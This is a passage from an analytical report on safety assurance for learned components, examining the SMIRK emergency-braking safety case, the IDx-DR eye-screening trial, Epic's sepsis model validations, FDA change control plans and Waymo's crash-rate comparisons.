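As with the cake, the analysts could have refuted the defeater if crews never used the duct in flight, or had someone accept the remaining doubt if crews used it only in rare emergencies. Because crews used it routinely, the analysts would have had to revise every claim that depended on this one. If starting the engines takes ten minutes and a flight lasts eight hours, the duct is hot for about 50 times as long as they assumed, so a rating of "tolerable" would need a new justification. To restore the argument, engineers would have to change the aircraft or its use, for instance by shielding the duct or keeping it shut in flight. They would then write a new claim about the change and look for doubts about that claim.

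In 2020, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced Assurance 2.0, a method built on defeaters. They want each step of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. Whoever writes the argument then has to state assumptions they would otherwise leave out. For example, "we have controlled the fuel leaks from the couplings and pipes" proves that no fuel can reach the duct only if fuel has no other way into the bay. Once that assumption is written down, a mechanic who remembers the overflowing valve can see that it is false.

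Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose the Nimrod fleet had a fire of this kind once in 60 years on average. It would still have a 61% chance of going 30 years without one, so 30 years without a fire is only weak evidence that the fleet is safe. People writing a safety case should keep working on it until they know of no credible doubt that would change the decision, and should record any smaller doubts that remain. This standard is demanding, but it still depends on somebody thinking of the doubt.

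That is a reason to assign someone to refute the case. Kelly noted that organisations train people to write safety cases and neglect the skills needed to criticise them. QinetiQ's role shows that independence is not enough, since an independent adviser may never open the reports. A reviewer also needs time, access to the system and the people who use it, and the authority to withhold approval. OpenAI's dissent report, covered in a later section, is a recent attempt to record objections.

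Engineers also have to reopen the argument when the system or the evidence changes. In the Nimrod case, they could have linked the claim about leaking couplings to the maintenance records and set a rule to reopen H73 if leaks exceeded the claimed rate. The records would have triggered that rule at once. The duct that burst in XV227, well before XV230's last flight, would have been another reason to re-examine H73.

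### Questions to ask of any safety case

The failures in the Nimrod case suggest what to check in others:

- Did the people who operate and maintain the system help to write the argument, and do they agree with its description of how they use it?
- Which hazards are still open or unrated, and who decided that the system could go into service with them?
- Has anyone confirmed that each safeguard exists and works in the system as it is today?
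- If the authors rely on a good record, how much exposure does it cover, and was the system in its present form and use at the time? What happened to the near misses?
- Who tried to refute the argument, what did they find, and what changed as a result? If the safety case contains no defeaters at all, probably nobody looked for them.
- What event in service would make the authors withdraw a claim, and who is watching for it?
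- Could the review have ended in a refusal, or had the organisation already decided to go ahead?

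## A published safety case for a pedestrian-detection network

Outsiders can seldom examine the safety case for a learned component as closely as Haddon-Cave examined the Nimrod's, but they can for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for cars. A Swedish group of companies and researchers built SMIRK so that others could study how to argue its safety. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present the whole argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and released the code, images and test reports with it.

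SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its neural network is an old, small, off-the-shelf detector, so its scores don't show what a current car can do. It is useful as a worked example because a reader can follow each step from hazard to test result and check the arithmetic.

The simulated car has a radar and one camera. When the radar detects an object, SMIRK calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the object behaves plausibly, for example that it is not flying. If the object passes all these checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

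The argument follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), guidance from the University of York. AMLAS divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, and together the stages require 34 documents, data sets and other items. Borg and colleagues believe they were the first to apply all of AMLAS without a co-author who had helped write it.

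### Scope

The top claim is that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements within a stated operational design domain. The team chose ideal conditions for this domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear weather, with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

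The evidence at this stage consists of descriptions of the system, the component and the domain. The argument leaves out deliberate attacks. The developers also assume that everything around the learned component complies with ISO 26262, the main automotive safety standard, according to *SMIRK*, the code repository of RISE, the research institute responsible for the system.

### From two hazards to limits on the network

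All the partners met in a workshop and identified two hazards that can kill. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which engineers call ghost braking. The driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but has no chance to counteract sudden full braking.

The system requirement covers both hazards by requiring SMIRK to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into two requirements for the learned component. It must recognise pedestrians whenever the radar reports a collision less than four seconds away, and reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. They then set numerical limits.

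| Hazard | Limit |
|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m |
| Missed pedestrian | Miss at most 7% within 50 m |
| Missed pedestrian | Miss a pedestrian within 80 m in two or more of five consecutive images in at most 1% of such sequences |
| Ghost braking | Produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 m |

The component must also locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, process ten images a second, and recognise people regardless of their pose, size or appearance. The 80 m distance fits the four-second rule, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 m in that time.

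The evidence for these requirements is a formal inspection, in which reviewers from the partner organisations read the document separately and then compared their findings. The inspection led the team to add the requirements on size and appearance. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and an earlier study inspired the limits on misses and false positives. Nobody calculated any of these figures from the hazards. The team reports validating the 93% in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, which shows that SMIRK can reach it, but not that missing 7% of pedestrians is acceptable.

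Dong and colleagues describe a method in which engineers use a systematic hazard study to list what can go wrong. The engineers then draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that could cause an accident and the probability of each. They can base the tolerable accident rate on human performance or on the performance of a system with no learned component.

As an invented example, suppose a car is on course to hit a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours, and the driver fails to brake in one of 20 such cases. Without SMIRK, the car would hit someone without braking once in 200,000 hours. If the regulator allows one such collision in 10 million hours, SMIRK may fail in at most 2% of the cases where the driver fails to brake.

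To turn that into a limit per image, engineers need to know how misses cluster. If the network missed 7% of images independently at random, it would miss a pedestrian in all five images of a sequence fewer than twice per million sequences. If it instead missed every image of 7% of pedestrians, SMIRK would fail in 7% of encounters, well above the tolerable 2%. The limit on five-image sequences is meant to detect such clusters.

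### Data

The simulations used eight pedestrians and five plain shapes from the simulator's catalogue. The shapes stand in for everything on the road that is not a person. Each pedestrian went through the same 616 scripted scenarios, and each shape went through 20. In the pedestrian scenarios, the pedestrian either crossed from one side or the other at various speeds, angles and distances, or moved along the road.

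At this stage the team claims that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. They support this with another formal inspection, automated checks on the images, and the simulator's record of which pixels belong to the pedestrian. To check the balance, the team compared the data with Swedish accident statistics. Men account for 57% of pedestrians killed and 50% of those in the data set, women for 31% and 37.5%, and children and young adults for 12% and 12.5%.

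To keep the tests honest, the team put each figure in only one of three data sets.

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

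With this split, the data is balanced only as a whole. The training set contains two men, one woman and no children.

### Training and the out-of-distribution detector

The claim about training is that the team developed the model appropriately and that the model meets the requirements on the internal test data. The evidence is a development log and the test results. The developers trained the network, which has about 7.5 million parameters, for ten passes over the training part of the development data. They kept images from the same video in the same part of the data, so that they would not validate the network on images almost identical to those used in training.

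The network draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. The testers count a detection as correct if this box and the true one overlap by at least half the area they cover together. A false positive can therefore be a badly fitting box around a real person, in which case braking would be right.

The network alone failed the internal test. Its false-positive rate was 0.42%, four times the limit, although the developers had set its confidence threshold to meet that limit on the development data. It mistook cones and spheres for people. The team relied on the out-of-distribution detector to fix this.

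The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. Because it was trained only on the development images, it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and leaves the braking to the driver.

The developers tried several inputs to the autoencoder. Given the whole image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog but not a cone, which changed too little of the picture. They got the best results by cropping the image to the detected object and stretching the crop to the proportions of an average pedestrian. The autoencoder still could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 m away.

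On the internal test data, it rejected every cone and sphere and cut the false positives within 80 m from 444 to 13. It also caused SMIRK to miss 20 more pedestrian images, out of about 101,000.

### Verification with three new pedestrians

The claim at the verification stage is that the model meets all its requirements on data not used to develop it. Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that had not worked on the model, ran the tests on 208,884 images.

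| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, well within the limit. SMIRK detected the pedestrian in 98% of the images that contain one. The 94.4% is a narrow pass because the testers divided by all images, including those of shapes.

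Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets every requirement. For the five-image sequences, however, they compare the result with a limit of 3%, although their written requirement sets the limit at 1%. Under the 1% limit, the network passes on its own but fails once the out-of-distribution detector is added.

The detector performed much worse here than in the internal test. It removed 307 false positives within 80 m but added 2,762 misses, raising the total from 210 to 2,972. Of the added misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, and all were within 50 m. The pedestrians in the internal test wore clothes much like those in the training data, while the worker's clothes were probably unfamiliar to the autoencoder. The autoencoder measures only how unfamiliar an object is, so it cannot distinguish an unfamiliar person from any other unfamiliar object.

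The testers could have noticed this, because they also reported results separately for groups of images, called slices, such as near, running, partly hidden, male, female and child pedestrians. They examined the child slice most closely, calling it the most troublesome, and showed that SMIRK meets the limits for children within 80 m. They did not make the same check for the worker, who is the only man in the verification data.

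All three pedestrians went through the same scenarios, so the worker should appear in about as many images within 50 m as the child, or about 29,000. His 2,546 added misses would then give a miss rate of roughly 9%, which is above the 7% limit. The overall miss rate of 3.2% is below the limit because the other two pedestrians have very few misses. The result is also hard to reconcile with the requirement to recognise people regardless of appearance.

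SMIRK's design makes such misses more serious, because SMIRK ignores an object for the rest of the encounter once the detector has rejected it. If it rejects a pedestrian in the first image, it cannot correct the mistake in later ones, whereas the warehouse truck in the earlier example had twenty chances to report a man in its path.

The network performed even worse on partly hidden pedestrians, whose bounding box touches the edge of the image. It missed 16% of these images on its own and 22% with the detector. The team lists this weakness in the log of known errors that AMLAS requires, but sets no separate limit for it. If the requirements had applied the 7% limit to each slice, both problems would have counted as failures.

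The test also covers less than the number of images suggests. The 202,712 pedestrian images show only three different human figures, so they provide far fewer than 202,712 independent trials for the 3/n limit.

### Deployment in the simulated car

The last claim is that the component still meets its requirements as part of the whole system. Combining the pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction with the car's distance and speed gives 2,430 types of scenario. The testers chose 25 that together include every pair of values, such as "child" with "far away". They used the same method to choose 13 more scenarios with shapes, and repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

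SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, avoided a collision in 23, and never braked for a shape. In one collision, it had slowed the car from 11 to about 3 metres per second. In the other, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second. Both collisions count as passes because the test was whether SMIRK braked.

The second collision deserved more investigation. At a closing speed of 19 metres per second, the car had about a second to brake, and full braking would normally have slowed it by several metres per second in that time. The testers recorded no delay, but they started timing when the radar first reported an imminent collision, so their measure would not show whether that report was late.

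The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked each time. This is weak reassurance, because if SMIRK failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters, it would still pass four independent scenarios 69% of the time.

### What the ISO documents ask of such a component

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to a component like this in a real car. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. Developers have to rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it, and apply stricter methods to the worse ones. The standard would cover SMIRK's hardware and ordinary code, but a network can mistake a cone for a person without malfunctioning.

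ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, which arise without a malfunction. Developers have to test the system in known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and change the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard was still a draft when Borg and colleagues wrote their paper, and ISO published it as a full standard in June 2022.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It was still a proposal when Kläs and colleagues referred to it in 2022. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full standard. Much of it overlaps with AMLAS. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, justify the data, test the component, monitor it in use and assemble the evidence into an argument.

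ISO 21448 requires a search for unknown hazards, and this is the weakest part of SMIRK's safety case. Its testers tried planned combinations of known factors in a simulator that contains only what somebody has scripted.

### From the simulator to a real road

The safety case was feasible because SMIRK has one task, a narrow domain and a simulator that labels every image. The team could list every kind of pedestrian in the domain from the simulator's catalogue. The safety case was still large, and each condition added to the domain, such as rain or a second pedestrian, would mean more requirements, data and tests.

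The simulator also makes one claim in the argument much too easy to support. AMLAS requires evidence that the test platform represents the platform on which the system will operate. SMIRK is tested and operates in the same simulator, so the claim is true. It would be false for a real car, and RISE warns that nobody should ever use SMIRK in one.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's background hardly varies apart from moving clouds, so the network has never had to distinguish pedestrians from signposts, cows or shadows. They also note that all the pedestrians share one radar signature and all the shapes share a simpler one, which may have affected the results of the system tests. In an earlier study, Borg and a different group of researchers ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results. Separate evidence is therefore needed that results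 from either simulator match those on a real road.

They expect the requirements to carry over to real cars, and the work on data and deployment to change most. That seems right, and failures in the simulator may carry over better than passes. If a detector rejects a simulated construction worker, engineers have good reason to test it on real people in high-visibility clothing, but if it accepts him, they know only that it can detect one computer-generated figure in perfect light.

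A developer could test the simulator by repeating some of its scenarios on a closed track with dummies and comparing the results. If the simulator correctly predicted both the detections and the misses, the developer would have some reason to trust its results in scenarios too dangerous or too numerous to stage. Estimating how often each scenario occurs in traffic would still require data from real driving.

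A regulator assessing a safety case for a real car would also need to know who had taken responsibility for the remaining risk. In this project, the industrial partners were so wary of liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which does little harm in research.

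## Clinical validation: an eye-screening system and a sepsis alert

SMIRK's testers had only a simulator, but medical researchers can test a learned component on real patients. IDx-DR, an American system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, went through a trial with pre-set targets before its maker could sell it. The Epic Sepsis Model, also American, warns hospital staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was already running in hundreds of hospitals when outside researchers found that it performed much worse than its developer had reported.

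### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, and treatment works best early, but fewer than half of US patients keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. IDx-DR is software that lets family doctors' offices do the examination. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software checks that they are clear enough. Detectors, most of them neural networks, then look for typical lesions. The software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, and no specialist looks at the photographs.

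Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease at ten primary care practices. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training.

A diagnostic trial also needs a reference standard, the best available answer to compare the device with. Certified photographers took a second set of images with a different camera. These images were in stereo and covered more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote, without seeing IDx-DR's results.

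| Measure | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of people with the disease whom the device flags | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity: share of people without it whom the device clears | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The specificity in the table is slightly higher than these counts give because it corrects for a change in recruitment. To find enough cases, the investigators began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar partway through the trial.

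Abràmoff and colleagues report that the device exceeded its 85% sensitivity target. Its estimated sensitivity did, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial gives strong evidence only that sensitivity is above 75%.

These results exclude 73 people who completed the trial. The software rejected the photographs of 33 of them, even after repeated attempts and drops to widen the pupils, and ten of those 33 had the disease. Counting those ten as misses lowers sensitivity to 83%, though in practice they would be harmed only if the clinic failed to send them to a specialist. The other 40 had no complete reference grading, so Abràmoff and colleagues calculated what sensitivity would be if the device had been wrong about every one of them. The result was 80.7%, and the lower end of the interval was 76.7%, still above 75%.

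An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory data set. The experts in that test had graded the same flat photographs that the software analysed, so disease that was not visible in them could not count as a miss. The ten-point drop shows how much a laboratory score can overstate a component's performance. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, eye specialists had found between 33% and 73% of cases, so 87% may still be an improvement on ordinary care.

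The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

### Why the endpoints were fixed in advance

IDx, which made the device and paid for the trial, discussed the endpoints (the measurements that decide whether a trial has succeeded) with the FDA beforehand. A contractor then locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the data were final. Nobody analysed the results partway through.

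Without such rules, a company has many chances to pass. Under the trial's design, a device with a true sensitivity of exactly 75% had a 2.5% chance of passing on that measure. If the company could run ten independent analyses and report the best, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. Real analyses of the same patients overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 2.5%. This can happen without cheating, because researchers can leave out some blurred images or move a threshold, and each choice may seem reasonable at the time. Readers could spot the loosened limit in SMIRK's safety case only because its requirements were public.

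The company later paired a new version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye. It relied on a new study rather than the old result. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that study, which took place at eight practices in 2023. Enrolment began on 3 March, but the public registration of the endpoints is dated 29 March, so outsiders can't confirm from the register that the endpoints were settled before the first patients enrolled.

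### The Epic sepsis model outside its developer's data

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic Systems' patient-record software. The software includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

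Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give 50%.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. External validation means testing a model on patients outside the data used to develop it, and here the testers were also independent of Epic. Of the 38,455 hospital stays they examined, 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 63%.

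The model raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already treated many of the flagged sepsis cases in time. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received prompt antibiotics, and these are the patients an alert might have helped.

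Epic replied that Michigan had set the alert threshold too low, which would produce more false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The company also cited a study at a South Carolina health system that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, which would matter more than any AUC if it held up.

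### Labels, timing and changing patients

Much of the gap came from the label, the definition of sepsis used to decide whether a prediction was correct. Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, told the University of Michigan in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, but he did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis.

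*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the definition of sepsis can affect a model's measured performance. The study compared one set of scores from a newer version of Epic's model, covering 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts, with three established definitions. The AUC was 85%, 89% or 94%, depending on the definition.

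Timing can make an even larger difference. Epic had dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. By then the patient's record contains signs that a doctor suspects sepsis, and a model can score well by picking up those signs. Another Michigan team evaluated the original model on 77,000 adults, as the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes:

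| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| From the whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The last row is the closest to what a hospital wants from an early warning, and it is barely better than a coin toss.

Distribution shift may have widened the gap further, because the model was developed on patients from three other health systems in 2013 and tested on patients in Michigan in 2018. The model's accuracy varies with the kind of patient. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

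A single hospital's patient population can also change over time. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as a possible cause, but notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff and beds. A count of alerts alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

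### Why rare diseases produce more false alarms

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the accuracy of the test. If a fraction p of patients have the disease, the share is

sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose a test has the accuracy that IDx-DR achieved in its trial, and clinics use it on 1,000 people at a time.

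| People with the disease | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 209 | 71 | 75% |
| 70 | 61 | 86 | 41% |
| 30 | 26 | 90 | 22% |
| 10 | 9 | 92 | 9% |

The first row is close to the eye trial, where about a quarter of participants had the disease. Sepsis is much rarer, at 7% of stays in the 2021 study and around 3% in more recent studies. Even a sepsis model as accurate as IDx-DR would therefore produce mostly false alarms. A false alarm from the eye test leads to one visit to a specialist, whereas nurses who receive false alarms all day may start to ignore them.

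### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all tuned it this way. Its AUC was 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version at the same sites. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was 80% to 90%.

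When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, however, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or send its staff too many alerts. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

These AUCs also depend on what counts as one prediction. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version in three Boston-area hospitals, without local tuning. When they judged each stay by its highest score, the AUC was 86%, with six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC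 fell to 62%, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hour-by-hour figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, because sepsis is far less likely to begin in any given eight hours than at some point in the stay.

### Approving changes before they happen

The FDA authorised IDx-DR as locked software, but manufacturers want to retrain their models as they collect data. If they had to apply again for each significant change, they would either stop improving the device or spend much of their time on applications. However, retraining can make a model worse, so the agency can't allow the changes without reviewing them.

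The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The right-hand column gives an invented example for an eye-screening device.

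| Part of the plan | What it must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain once a year on new photographs from the same camera |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them | Release a new version only if it reaches 85% sensitivity on 400 patients whose images nobody has used before |
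| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | The new version may refer more healthy people, so track referrals for three months |

According to the FDA's 2024 edition, the protocol covers how the manufacturer manages data, retrains the model, evaluates performance and updates devices in use. It extends pre-set endpoints to future versions. As with any retrained component, the test is useful only if the manufacturer collects new cases each time.

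A plan covers only the changes it specifies. Those changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to turn an eye-screening device into a test for heart disease. Manufacturers still need a new submission for some changes, according to Mondaq's summary of the guidance.

Devices built on generative models, which produce free text or images, are harder to fit into this scheme because their makers can't list every possible output and may not control the underlying model. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting, in November 2024, on these devices. A later section covers whether change control suits general-purpose models.

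### Recalls and monitoring after release

Few AI devices have had to undergo a trial like IDx-DR's to reach the market. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, according to TechTarget. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, under which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require prospective testing, in which researchers enrol patients and then see how the device performs.

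In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them (6.3%). Most of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. They sorted devices by whether their FDA summaries reported a prospective trial, a test on existing data or neither, but they do not give the total for each group, so readers can't tell from the letter how common prospective validation is. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA could not confirm the study's numbers.

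The link between missing validation and recalls is less certain than it appears from the 2.8 figure. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. Devices without information on clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall hazard of those with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no difference.

Recall counts also lack a measure of exposure, so a device may have no recalls because few people use or check it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee, Kramer and colleagues' data but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible reason is that their devices are in more clinics and examine more patients, so faults have more chances to show up. Without the number of patients examined, nobody can tell which explanation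 is right.

Hospitals can monitor a model's input data for problems. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) describes a system that compares recent patients with earlier ones. At one hospital, it detected shifts when the numbers of two routine blood tests changed. It detected no shift at the two hospitals that upgraded a third test, although engineers might have expected the upgrade to cause trouble.

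Checking whether the predictions are still correct is harder once staff act on them. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that researchers use to score the alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their results may have been inflated because the alerts were live at all four health systems. The Massachusetts researchers avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from clinicians, but a hospital can do that only while nobody depends on the alerts.

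## Waymo's crash rates and what they leave out

Medical device recall records lack a measure of exposure, so nobody can turn them into a rate. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes both its crashes and its miles. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. On its data hub, Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes.

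### Three serious crashes where people would have had 58

The unrounded reduction of 94.82% implies that people would have had about 58 such crashes and Waymo's cars had 3, a difference of 55. The rates for each area give the same total, apart from rounding.

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of people | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92 million | 10 | 1 |
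| San Francisco Bay Area | 82 million | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67 million | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21 million | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 9 million | 2 | 0 |

A count of 3 could easily have been 1 or 6 by chance. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the 95% interval around 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with 58, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%, which is large even at the low end.

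Such a small count is also sensitive to how Waymo classifies each crash. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. An earlier update, Waymo (2026), reported a 94% reduction and 47 fewer serious crashes up to March, which also implies 3 serious crashes. The count therefore didn't rise in the next three months, but late police reports could still change that. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

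### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo compares its crash rate with a benchmark, the rate human drivers would have had on the same roads. To estimate that rate, it starts with state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a comparison.

Waymo then adjusts for where in each area its cars drive. In an invented example, people have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and do a tenth of their driving downtown, so they average 2.6. If they did 60% of their driving downtown, as a taxi fleet might, they would average 5.6, and that is the rate the fleet should be compared with. A fleet that has 2.6 crashes per million miles looks no better than people before the adjustment and 54% better after it. This is the same weighting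 by operational profile that the warehouse truck needed.

The adjustment accounts for location but not time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so the benchmark is probably too low if Waymo's taxis do more of their driving at night than people do.

The crash rates being compared also have to use the same units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the police record one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo knows only its own cars' miles, so it has to count crashed vehicles per mile. Across the US in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would make its cars look much worse than they are.

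Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, and raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. The adjusted human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those rates are probably too low.

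The choice of outcome makes a larger difference. Waymo's reduction is 95% for serious injuries and 82% for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. The hub also used to show police-reported crashes. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that it removed them because Californian police records miss many crashes without injuries and are therefore hard to compare with other states' records. The figures can still be downloaded. Later that year Waymo also dropped its comparison for crashes with any property damage, because new federal rules no longer required companies to report all of them. Both reasons are sound, but Waymo made these choices after seeing the data, whereas the company behind IDx-DR had to settle its endpoints in advance.

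### What an insurers' institute found

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It used the crash reports that driverless-car companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. These reports include many scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read the description of each crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

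The researchers started with 1,692 records. After removing duplicates and events that did not qualify, such as a parking barrier hitting a car, they had 736 crashes. They judged 159 of these to be reportable or possibly reportable, and kept both groups to avoid making the driverless cars look safer than they were. Of the 159, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles.

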